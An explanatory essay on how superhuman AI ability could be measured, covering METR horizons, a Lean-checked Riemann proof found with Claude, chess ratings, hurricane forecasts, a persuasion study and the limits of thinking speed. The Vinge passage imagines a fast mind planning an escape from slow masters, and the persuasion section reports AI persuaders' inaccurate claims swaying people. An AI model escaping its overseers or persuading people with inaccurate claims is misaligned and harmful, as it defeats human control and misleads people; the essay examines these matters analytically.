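Some tasks have no human completion time because no person has finished them. An AI that solved one, as OpenAI's technology did with the Navier-Stokes problem, would get no credit on METR's scale unless someone invented a human time for the task. Other tasks, such as copying out a million numbers by hand, take a long time only because people are slow at them. A program could copy the numbers in a moment, but that would not be evidence that it can plan.

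METR explains that the horizon measures only the difficulty of the task, though people also often mistake it for the time an AI can work on its own. METR adds that AIs are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An AI with a 40-hour horizon could take ten hours or ten minutes to finish a task that takes a person 40 hours.

Despite these problems, METR's measure is useful because it puts very different tasks on one scale and has produced a remarkably steady trend over several years. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AIs. The trend is good evidence that AI has improved rapidly at well-defined software tasks, but much weaker evidence of how long a project a company could now hand over to an AI.

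### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Both ARC-AGI and METR's horizon use human performance as the standard. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In 2026 Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues argued that human-like generality is the wrong goal because people are specialised too. They proposed judging a system by how well it adapts to new tasks. Their alternative goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", is an AI that can learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do.

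Measuring how efficiently a system adapts works even for tasks that no person can do unaided, where human time is undefined. Suppose two systems learn to predict how a new class of materials behaves, and one reaches a given accuracy after 1,000 examples and the other after 100,000. A tester can conclude that the first adapted more efficiently. The proposal also allows for specialists, so a system wouldn't lose marks for skills it had never learned, such as writing poetry.

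It doesn't remove the problem of hidden experience. The first system might have needed fewer examples because its developer had already trained it on similar materials. Someone would also have to decide which tasks are important, just as someone has to choose the "domains of interest" in Bostrom's definition.

The proposal also refers to what a system could learn, while most definitions of superintelligence refer to what it can do. A tester can only observe the tasks the system has tried to learn. If it succeeded on all 50 tasks chosen at random from an agreed list, the tester could be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than about 6% of the rest. That might be enough for "virtually all" tasks on the list, but the result wouldn't apply to tasks nobody had thought to include.

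## What can be tested above the best human level

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero) lie on one straight line, apart from a set that mathematicians already understood. The zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out.

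The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Nobody has read all of it, but Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct a day after its release. So in mathematics, people can confirm that a machine has helped do something no human had managed, but many other fields have no method nearly as reliable.

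### Why checking is easier than finding

Someone could find the prime factors of 10,403 by dividing it by each prime in turn, and would succeed on the 26th attempt, with 101. Checking the answer takes only one multiplication (101 × 103 = 10,403). As the numbers get longer, finding the factors quickly becomes impractical, but a computer can still check them instantly.

Proofs can also be much easier to check than to find. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, with ten plausible moves at each. A blind search might have to go through 10^20 sequences of moves, while a checker only has to examine 20 steps. Mathematicians narrow the search with ideas about which moves are promising. Coming up with those ideas is the hard part, and a checker doesn't need them.

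Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks to find their proof. One independent checker accepted the finished version in under 28 minutes and another in just over three, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

Lean checks proofs with its kernel, a small program that applies fixed rules of logic. The kernel could have bugs, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Two of the checkers used on this proof also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect one.

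People still had to check that Alpöge had proved the right statement. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement in a file, but not that this statement is the Riemann Hypothesis, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that Alpöge's code proved that statement and assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The people who certified the result therefore had to understand a short statement and the checker's rules, but not the argument. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, the mathematician Daniel Litt thought the proof was extremely likely to be correct, but said that no human understood it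 yet.

As with the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the number of lines is a poor guide to the difficulty. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge admitted his code was "full of garbage". According to Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, a team of mathematicians soon compressed it to about 76,000 lines. That is less than half a per cent of the original length, for the same theorem.

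### Success rates, guidance and other subjects

A proof is a single success, so it doesn't show how often the system succeeds. Anthropic has not published a list of all the problems it gave Claude. OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once in October, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Those results would be much more impressive if they came from 1,000 attempted problems than from 100,000.

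A company can also publish only its results on problems that turned out to be easy for its AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that such selection can no longer be the explanation, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as the one to watch. Yudkowsky is right that nobody chose this problem after seeing which ones were easy, but to estimate a success rate, testers would need a list of problems chosen in advance and a record of every attempt.

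It is also unclear how much Alpöge contributed. According to Hindustan Times, he started from a 1969 argument in which Sergei Stepanov proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier setting. Stepanov's method uses a tool from calculus that fails for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with transformations applied one after another. Claude then suggested that the argument needed √X transformations for a sum of length X. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out. He hasn't revealed his prompts or how much computing power he used, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

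An earlier attempt allows a rough comparison. In August, Anthropic reported that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, while he mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line. The previous record was 41.6%.

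Claude failed when the user only encouraged it but succeeded when an expert helped, which suggests that the expert mattered. But Alpöge may also have had a newer model, and he probably used more computing power. To separate these effects, a tester would have to run the same model with the same amount of computing power on many problems, with and without expert help. Even then, the comparison would only apply to problems that experts knew how to approach.

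The proof also does not show that people could never have found one themselves. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI. It still has gaps, but if he can fill them, he will have reached the same result unaided.

Understanding AI raises the possibility that the intelligence needed for this proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, so that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. In an example from Mowshowitz, Claude was much better at helping to prove the hypothesis than at predicting that it would be proved. When someone asked it how likely a proof was within a 40-day window, it estimated 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

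### Chess ratings above the human range

Chess provides something that a single proof can't, which is a scale that continues past the best human. The Elo system predicts results with the formula

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D / 400))

where D is a player's rating lead and E is the share of the points the player should win, with a draw counting as half a point. With a lead of 400, E is 1 / 1.1, or about 91%. Players who do better than the formula predicts gain rating points, and players who do worse lose them.

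Deep Blue could evaluate 200 million positions a second when it beat Kasparov (Strogatz, 2022, *Can Computers Be Mathematicians?*). Once programs were beating every human, people were no longer useful opponents for measuring progress, but the programs could play one another. Suppose program A scores 91% against the best human, program B scores 91% against A, and program C scores 91% against B. C's Elo rating is then 1,200 points above the best human's, although the two have never played. The Elo formula predicts that C would score 99.9% against that person.

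This makes it possible to apply the AI Futures Project's margin for superintelligence, a lead over the best human of twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, has a rating of about 2,840. If "professional" means a grandmaster, the median is roughly 2,500, and the threshold is

2,840 + 2 × (2,840 − 2,500) = 3,520

The best versions of Stockfish are rated around 3,650 on lists for chess programs, so they pass. But if "professional" also includes somewhat weaker players and the median is 2,400, the threshold rises to 3,720 and Stockfish fails.

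The two sets of ratings aren't fully comparable either. Programs' ratings come almost entirely from games against other programs, and an error of 150 points in matching the two scales would be enough to reverse the first result. Stockfish is undoubtedly far better than any human at chess, but even here, whether it is better by this particular margin depends on who counts as a professional and how well the scales match.

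Chess may also have a ceiling. Top programs draw so many games from the normal starting position that organisers often make them start from unbalanced ones. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a perfect program would draw with a nearly perfect one, and ratings would eventually level off.

Few other fields allow ratings like these, which require contests with a clear winner, a range of opponents of similar strength, and enough games to average out luck. Go and competitive programming come close to meeting these requirements. Surgery and government don't, because two surgeons can't perform the same operation on the same patient and two governments can't run the same country through the same decade.

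### Four ways of checking an ability

Abilities can be sorted by how a tester would find out whether the AI had done well.

| How testers check the result | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A machine checks it | proofs, code with tests, games | someone has to state the goal exactly |
| Later events settle it | forecasts | distant events take years to arrive |
| Testers measure the effect on people | persuasion, teaching | a large effect may not be a good one |
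| People give their opinion | strategy, philosophy, long-range policy | the judges may be less capable than the AI |

The strength of the evidence varies within each row. A proof covers every case, but a test of a program covers only the inputs that testers try. A program could sort a million lists correctly and still fail on an empty one. Testers can still compare the speed of two working programs at any level of ability, because they can measure it without understanding how either program works.

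### Forecasting hurricanes

A weather forecast can be checked against the weather that follows, which the forecaster can't have seen in advance. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, up to 6 September, Google DeepMind's model had predicted the paths of the season's Atlantic and Pacific storms more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. For forecasts five days ahead, its errors were as much as 30% smaller.

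A 30% smaller error doesn't make the model 30% better at forecasting in general, because it only matched the official forecasts of storm intensity. A method that combines several models and corrects their biases did better than both.

The center's own report for 2025 also named DeepMind's model the top performer for storm tracks, according to ClickOrlando (2026), so the 2026 results were not a one-off. The 2026 results are also a stricter test than the historical one in Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). In that test, which used storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

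The center's forecasters can consult DeepMind's model, so the comparison is between the AI alone and experts who have its help. The experts did worse, but they deliberately give up some accuracy for consistency, because a city can't begin an evacuation, cancel it six hours later and then begin again. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the lowest average error, but its predicted track changed much more from one forecast to the next than the official one did. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center who compiled the figures, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Average error is an objective measure, but people still have to decide whether it is the right one for judging forecasts.

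Forecasting can be tested above the best human level, because a forecaster who makes smaller errors than any person still gets a better score. A hurricane season provides hundreds of five-day forecasts to check, but a tester has to wait thirty years for the first results of thirty-year forecasts. A single forecast is also weak evidence. Understanding AI reports that expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, seven famous problems that include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026. The later proof of one of them doesn't show that they were bad forecasters, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

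### Persuading people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured persuasion without asking anyone to judge the arguments. Their four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The researchers assigned people at random and didn't tell them whether their partner was human.

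The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics, could research them in advance for pay, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Their improvement of about one point was not statistically significant. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than AI did.

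The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from how much it could write. It replied with 294 words on average in less than a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The original lead is still real, because a campaign that used AI would have no reason to slow it down. But the result suggests that AI had no special insight into what changes people's minds.

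When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had faded to 1.9 points and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations. The experiments used text conversations between strangers, so experienced politicians or trusted friends might do better. The study shows that AI beat some very good persuaders, but nobody knows whether those persuaders were the best.

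A measured effect can also be the wrong thing to maximise. People changed their minds more when a persuader made more factual claims, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Ranking advisers by how convincing they are could therefore place a careless adviser above a careful one.

### Ceilings and answer keys

Most tests of knowledge and reasoning consist of questions that people wrote and answered first, which puts a ceiling on what the tests can measure. An AI can show that it is faster than the experts, or that it knows more fields than any one of them, but it can't get credit for an answer the experts couldn't have recognised as right.

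Epoch AI worked with professional mathematicians to build FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems meant to leave plenty of room for improvement. According to the writer Benjamin Todd, models had reached 94% by September 2026. The remaining 6% may not all be room for improvement, because answer keys contain mistakes. If 6% of the answers in a key were wrong, a perfect mathematician would also score 94%. A model that scored higher might have seen the key during training and be repeating its errors.

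Differences between strong models also become hard to detect. On a test of 300 questions, a model with a true success rate of 94% gets 18 wrong on average, but luck alone could easily make that 14 or 22. A model that gets 12 wrong may be no better. Correcting the answer key and adding harder questions helps for a while, but people must be able to answer the new questions too.

One way to test AI without a ceiling set by human ability is to use unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can check. These tests don't need an answer key, which could contain errors, and a model that solves one of the problems has done something no person had. But nobody knows in advance how hard the problems are, or whether they can be solved at all, so the results don't provide a scale like chess ratings. If one AI solves three problems from a list and another solves six, the second isn't necessarily twice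 as capable. It may not even be better, since the first AI's three could include a much harder problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis.

### Why a failure shows less than a success

Claude's 650 ideas for proving the Riemann hypothesis failed in August, which could have suggested that the problem was far beyond AI. In October, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that a proof might take until 2050. Shortly before Alpöge announced his proof, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still expected one around 2035.

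A checked proof shows that a system could find that proof with the help and computing power it had. Failure is harder to interpret, because the system may have had too little time, the wrong tools or poor instructions, or the problem may have no solution. This is another example of the gap between competence and performance.

Repeated failures are stronger evidence of inability than a single failure, but not as strong as one might expect. A system with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt will still fail 100 times in a row 61% of the time (0.995^100). With a thousand attempts, the chance of failing every time falls below 1%. A developer who can run a thousand attempts and check the results by machine may therefore succeed where an evaluator with a small budget concluded that the system lacked the ability.

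Failures matter more than any single success in testing a claim that a system is superintelligent overall, because lasting weaknesses in several important domains would refute the claim. Failures also matter if a definition requires reliability, because the tester then needs to know how often the system succeeds, not just whether it can.

### When only people can judge

Machines can't check whether a foreign policy is wise or a philosophical argument is sound, and later events often don't settle it either. If a government follows an AI's advice and no war breaks out, nobody can rerun history to see whether one would have broken out without the advice. Foreign policy and philosophy surely belong to the "domains of interest" in Bostrom's definition, so a test for superintelligence can't simply leave them out.

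Testers could bring some of this work into the other groups. A strategist's plan depends on predictions, such as how competitors will respond to a lower price, and testers can score those within months. An organisation that makes the same kind of decision many times can run an experiment. A retailer with 200 shops could follow an AI's plan in a randomly chosen half and its managers' plan in the rest, then compare profits. This wouldn't work for a decision a country makes once in a generation. And an AI could be excellent at short-term predictions but have poor judgement about which long-term goals to pursue.

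Testers have to rely on human judges for whatever is left. A judge can rank two minds that are both more capable than the judge when the results are visible. A child who knows only the rules can tell which of two grandmasters won a game. Similarly, the kernel of Lean, a proof assistant, can reject a brilliant mathematician's faulty proof without having any mathematical insight.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, discusses a similar idea from political philosophy, Joseph Raz's argument that an authority can be legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. In Raz's account, people don't need to understand the authority's reasoning, but they must be able to assess its track record for themselves. Rost argues that a large enough gap in ability threatens that condition.

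Even without visible results, a judge much less capable than two AIs can help compare them, as long as it is slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Suppose the judge sees pairs of essays, one by each AI, and picks the better essay only 55% of the time. If its errors are independent, there is a better than 97% chance that after 400 pairs it will have picked the AI with the better essays more often.

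But if the judge is biased towards the weaker AI, more comparisons make the wrong result more likely. The weaker AI might write more confidently or include more facts, so that the judge picks the better essay only 45% of the time. After 400 pairs, the wrong AI would have a better than 97% chance of winning. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that this danger is real. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The participants were not trained judges and could not look anything up, but the AI systems in that study were less capable than those that labs have released since.

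A less capable judge can rank two more capable minds under some conditions, and testers can find out whether those conditions hold. Chess would be a good place to start. A researcher could show club players two moves suggested by different programs, ask which is better, and then have a much stronger program play on from both positions many times to see which move leads to better results. Repeating this with stronger and stronger programs would show how far above their own level people can still judge, and whether the programs' explanations help or mislead them.

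Testers could check judges in other fields by mixing in cases with known answers, such as arguments with a deliberately hidden error. They could also have a second AI look for flaws in the first AI's work, since people may be able to confirm flaws they wouldn't have found themselves. Rost cites evidence that weaker supervisors can partly oversee stronger models. But known answers exist only for cases that people or machines can already check. A judge who does well on those might still have a bias that appears only with better arguments, and in philosophy there may never be a later result that reveals it.

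## One mind run at different speeds

A system that beats people on a timed test may think better, or it may only think faster. Language models help separate the two because companies sell the same model at different speeds. Anthropic offers Claude Opus 5.5 in a fast mode that writes up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second as the standard mode, for $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes it as the same model, with "no change to intelligence or capabilities".

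GPT-6 Astra costs $10 and $50 at standard speed, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The fast version costs $20 and $100 through Vercel, which gives developers access to many firms' models. Vercel measured its speed at 84 tokens per second.

The weights are identical in both modes. A model's output is usually partly random, so two runs may differ, but neither speed gives better answers on average. Suppose an exam has 50 questions and a limit of one hour, and a model needs two minutes per question at standard speed, so it answers 30. At 2.5 times the speed, it needs 48 seconds per question and finishes all 50. If it gets 90% of its answers right at either speed, its score rises from 27 to 45.

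An operator can also slow a computer down or halt it indefinitely, as Genewein and colleagues point out. A model halted mid-sentence for a year would finish the sentence as if nothing had happened. How fast it thinks depends on the hardware and on what the customer pays. In early 2026, a 2.5-fold speed-up for Claude Opus 4.6 cost six times the standard rate, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. The same speed-up for Opus 4.8 cost only twice the standard rate, as *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode* reports.

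Users can also get quicker answers by lowering a model's effort setting. But then the model writes fewer tokens before it answers, so it is thinking less and may do worse.

### Spikes, tokens and bits

No standard unit exists for the speed of thought, and the obvious candidates disagree about whether people or machines are faster.

One way to compare speeds is to compare the basic parts. A neuron in the cortex typically fires a few times a second, while a modern processor's clock ticks about two billion times a second. But a clock tick is a tiny part of anything we would call a thought. At 84 tokens per second, the clock ticks about 24 million times per token.

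Tokens per second can be compared more directly with human typing and speech. An English token is about three-quarters of a word on average, so 84 tokens per second is about 3,800 words a minute. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives 120 words a minute for an advanced typist and 160 for comfortable narration. The model therefore produces words about 30 times as fast as the typist and 24 times as fast as the narrator.

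Zheng and Meister wanted a measure that would work for any kind of behaviour, so they used bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. English text carries only about one bit per character, because readers can often guess the next letter. The typist's rate is therefore

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

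Other activities have similar rates. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record-holder took in about 65 bits in 5.5 seconds of study, or 11.8 bits per second. The competitor was only looking and remembering during that time, so slow fingers can't be the main reason for the low rate. Across all the activities listed, rates range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

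Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses gather about 100 million times as much information as behaviour uses, and they don't know why the ratio is so large. Each of the six million cone cells in an eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, for a total of 1.6 billion bits per second. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person's behaviour.

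The 10-bit figure depends on what counts as behaviour. According to Case Western Reserve's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimate counts only differences that change the outcome of the task. How hard someone hits a key would therefore count for a pianist but not for a typist, whose text stays the same.

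The table compares people and machines on three of these measures. The last row, I/O speed, is based on an assumed reading speed for models of one 100,000-word book per second, which is roughly what current models can do.

| Measure | Person | Machine | Which is faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic signals per second | about 5, from one cortical neuron | about 2 billion clock ticks | machine, by 400 million times |
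| Words written per minute | 120 | about 3,800 | machine, by about 30 times |
| Bits taken in per second | about 1 billion, through the senses | about 500,000, as text | person, by 2,000 times |

None of these figures is enough to predict who will finish a task first, because that also depends on how many steps each side needs. A machine that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time, at 10,000 additions a second, takes 100 seconds. A person who uses the formula n(n + 1)/2 needs only three operations and, at 10 seconds each, finishes in 30 seconds.

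Bits per second also ignore difficulty. Choosing one of 32 chess moves conveys at most five bits, whether a beginner moves after one second or a grandmaster after ten minutes. By this measure, the beginner is 600 times as fast. Whether the Riemann hypothesis is true is a yes-or-no question, but nobody could answer it for 167 years, until Alpöge and Claude's proof in November 2026.

### A dog that thinks very fast

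Running a mind faster may not help if it can't find a good method. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of "doggy living", and he clearly expected the answer to be no. He called a human-level mind that merely ran faster "weak superhumanity", and thought that "strong superhumanity" would require more than speed.

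He still thought weak superhumanity could be dangerous. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than their prisoners. A prisoner could spend a year planning an escape while the masters experienced about 32 seconds. Bostrom's category of speed superintelligence covers minds like the prisoner's.

The dog argument is persuasive when a mind has no chance of success. If a dog can't grasp what a prime number is, it won't prove a theorem about primes in an hour or in a million hours. But the example doesn't separate ability from experience. A dog with a sped-up mind would have very little new to learn from in an ordinary house, and a person who spent a thousand years alone in an empty room might not discover much either. Vinge also allowed that a dog's mind might do better if someone "cleverly rewired" it first.

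Genewein and colleagues offer a similar thought experiment about a language model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. People developed general relativity a little over two centuries after Newton, with much the same brains as his contemporaries. But in that time they made new observations, invented new mathematics and taught it to their successors, so their success doesn't show that thinking time alone would have been enough.

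*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that fast AI systems could spend the equivalent of a million years learning a field of mathematics that is only five years old, or thousands of human lifetimes on one problem. No person can do either, and that much persistence would probably solve some problems.

According to computing theory, a person with enough time and paper can carry out any computer program by hand. Someone who evaluated one chess position per second, without sleeping, would need more than six years to do what Deep Blue did in one second, but could in principle choose the same moves. Extra time can replace quality here because the person has a method that works and can follow it, whereas a dog couldn't follow the instructions at any speed.

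Even with a method that works, more speed may help very little. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one turn further ahead multiplies the positions to examine by about 35. A computer that is 1,000 times as fast can look only about two turns further, one for each player (35² = 1,225). If the program skips moves that can't affect its choice, each turn may, at best, multiply the positions by only about 6, and the same speed-up then lets it look almost four turns further. Genewein and colleagues similarly attribute the big advances in such searches to better methods rather than brute force.

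### When more thinking stops helping

A faster machine lets a model think for more steps in the same wall-clock time. Experiments on reasoning length show that the benefit of those extra steps depends heavily on the task.

*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 models. Accuracy rose with computation and then levelled off, early for school-level word problems and much later for hard competition mathematics and advanced science questions. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks was essentially the same with reasoning limited to only 256 tokens as with no limit.

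Accuracy can also fall with more thinking. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model was prompted to wait and think more. As its average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, its accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3%, but at 15,980 tokens it had dropped to 70.3%. At 100 tokens per second, the model would reach its best accuracy in 11 seconds. A machine 14.5 times as fast could produce 15,980 tokens in the same time, but the result would be worse. It would do better to stop at 1,100 tokens and answer in less than a second.

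The best length of reasoning is greater for harder problems. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two models on 60 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition, with limits from 500 to 16,000 tokens, and accuracy peaked at about 12,000. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), some models did worse when they reasoned longer about simple questions with misleading mathematical details, while OpenAI's o3 stayed nearly perfect.

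*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports this rise and fall in many studies, and also that wrong answers often follow longer reasoning than right answers do. The second pattern is weak evidence that long reasoning does harm, because hard questions would cause both long reasoning and mistakes. The experiments that varied the length of reasoning on the same questions are better evidence.

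Most of these experiments used models much weaker than today's. GPT-6 Astra did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 games with more effort, so newer models may benefit more from long reasoning. The experiments therefore don't establish 1,100 or 12,000 tokens as a general limit.

Raising the token limit also has no effect if a model doesn't use the extra tokens. *ReasonLab* (2026) found one large improvement when researchers switched reasoning on, followed by a long plateau. At the medium setting, the models used only 7% to 20% of the tokens they were allowed.

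### Minds that choose their own speed

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) works out what might happen if minds could buy speed whenever they needed it. He imagines a future economy of "ems", detailed computer simulations of particular human brains. Nobody has built an em, but Hanson assumes that ems would think as the original people did, and that their owners could copy them and run them at different speeds.

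He expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. He explains on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that brains do many slow things at once, so computers could simulate them faster by using more hardware. Above a million times human speed, each further increase would cost more than the last, until no amount of money could buy more speed.

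An em would therefore run only as fast as its work justified. One that controlled a human-sized body would gain little from reacting much faster than the body could move. Managers would run fast, because one fast manager could coordinate many tasks without holding meetings. Ems on urgent projects would also pay for speed. Ems that work together need to talk, so Hanson expects speeds to cluster at a few standard levels, each about eight times the one below. He expects the typical level to be 1,000 times human speed.

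Retired ems could run very slowly to save money, though storing their memories would still cost something. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* gives a middle estimate of one ten-billionth of human speed for the slowest em worth running. An em running at that speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

"A year of work" is ambiguous in this economy. An em running at 1,000 times human speed experiences a year in under nine hours, so an employer who ordered a year of its work might expect the results the same day, or a thousand years' worth of results after a calendar year. The cost wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, because under Hanson's assumption an experienced year costs about the same at any speed, since the fast em needs 1,000 times the hardware for a thousandth of the time.

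Even stating the em's speed might not be enough. Hanson expects ems to run faster during leisure than at work. Suppose an em experiences 12 hours of work each day at 1,000 times human speed and 12 hours of leisure at 8,000 times. It then works for half of its experienced time but 89% of its calendar time.

Today's fast modes cost more than Hanson's rule predicts. Output from Claude Opus 4.8 in fast mode cost twice as much per token and arrived up to 2.5 times as fast, so an hour of continuous writing cost up to five times as much, compared with 2.5 times under Hanson's rule. Prices include profit, so this isn't a direct test of the rule. Providers can use a chip more efficiently by serving many customers at once, and they probably give up some of that efficiency to serve one customer faster.

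### Waiting for the rest of the world

If an em running at 1,000 times human speed asked a person a question and the reply took one minute, the em would experience nearly 17 hours of waiting. It could slow down or pause to experience less of the wait, but the reply would still take a minute.

Computer engineers calculate the effect of such delays with Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies it to AI-assisted chip design in the form

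S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

where f is the share of the original time that someone can speed up, s is how much faster that part becomes, and S is how much faster the whole job becomes. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 80 are thinking and 20 are experiments that nobody can hurry. With thinking 100 times as fast,

S = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8 / 100) ≈ 4.8

| Speed of thinking | Days of thinking | Days of experiments | Total days | Speed-up of the whole project |
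|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 80 | 20 | 100 | 1× |
| 10× | 8 | 20 | 28 | 3.6× |
| 100× | 0.8 | 20 | 20.8 | 4.8× |
| 1,000× | 0.08 | 20 | 20.08 | 4.98× |

No increase in thinking speed could make this project more than five times as fast. The same arithmetic applies to current products. If a coding agent spends 40% of its time waiting for tests to run, making it write 2.5 times as fast makes the whole job only about 1.6 times as fast.

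The 20 days of waiting could shrink, because a researcher with more time to think might design better experiments and need fewer of them. If that halved the waiting, the project would take 10.8 days and the speed-up would be 9.3. Simulations can also replace some experiments, but Genewein and colleagues note that nobody can simulate weather, living organisms or whole economies precisely enough to avoid all real-world tests. Thinking faster also doesn't speed up chemical reactions.

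Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same size. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites John Gustafson's 1988 reply that people often use extra computing power to do more work in the same time. The fast thinker in the example needs only 0.8 days of thought per project, so it could work on 100 projects in turn, thinking about one while it waited for experiments on the others. If the laboratory could run the experiments side by side, it might finish all 100 projects in about 100 days. Each answer would still take at least 20 days, but total output would be about 100 times that of someone thinking at ordinary speed and doing one project at a time.

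*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* allows for physical delays by assuming that AI would have to provide ten times as much research effort to make up for them. It still concludes that a century of technological progress within a decade is more likely than not. That may be right for fields where experiments are quick or can run in parallel, but it is harder to believe for a treatment whose effects take ten years to appear.

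### What to report instead of a speed

A tester can avoid most of these problems by reporting the steps a system needed, the computing power it used, and the wall-clock time it took on a stated machine. *ReasonLab* shows why these figures should record actual use, since a limit of 10,000 tokens is a poor measure of how much a model used if it stopped after 1,000.

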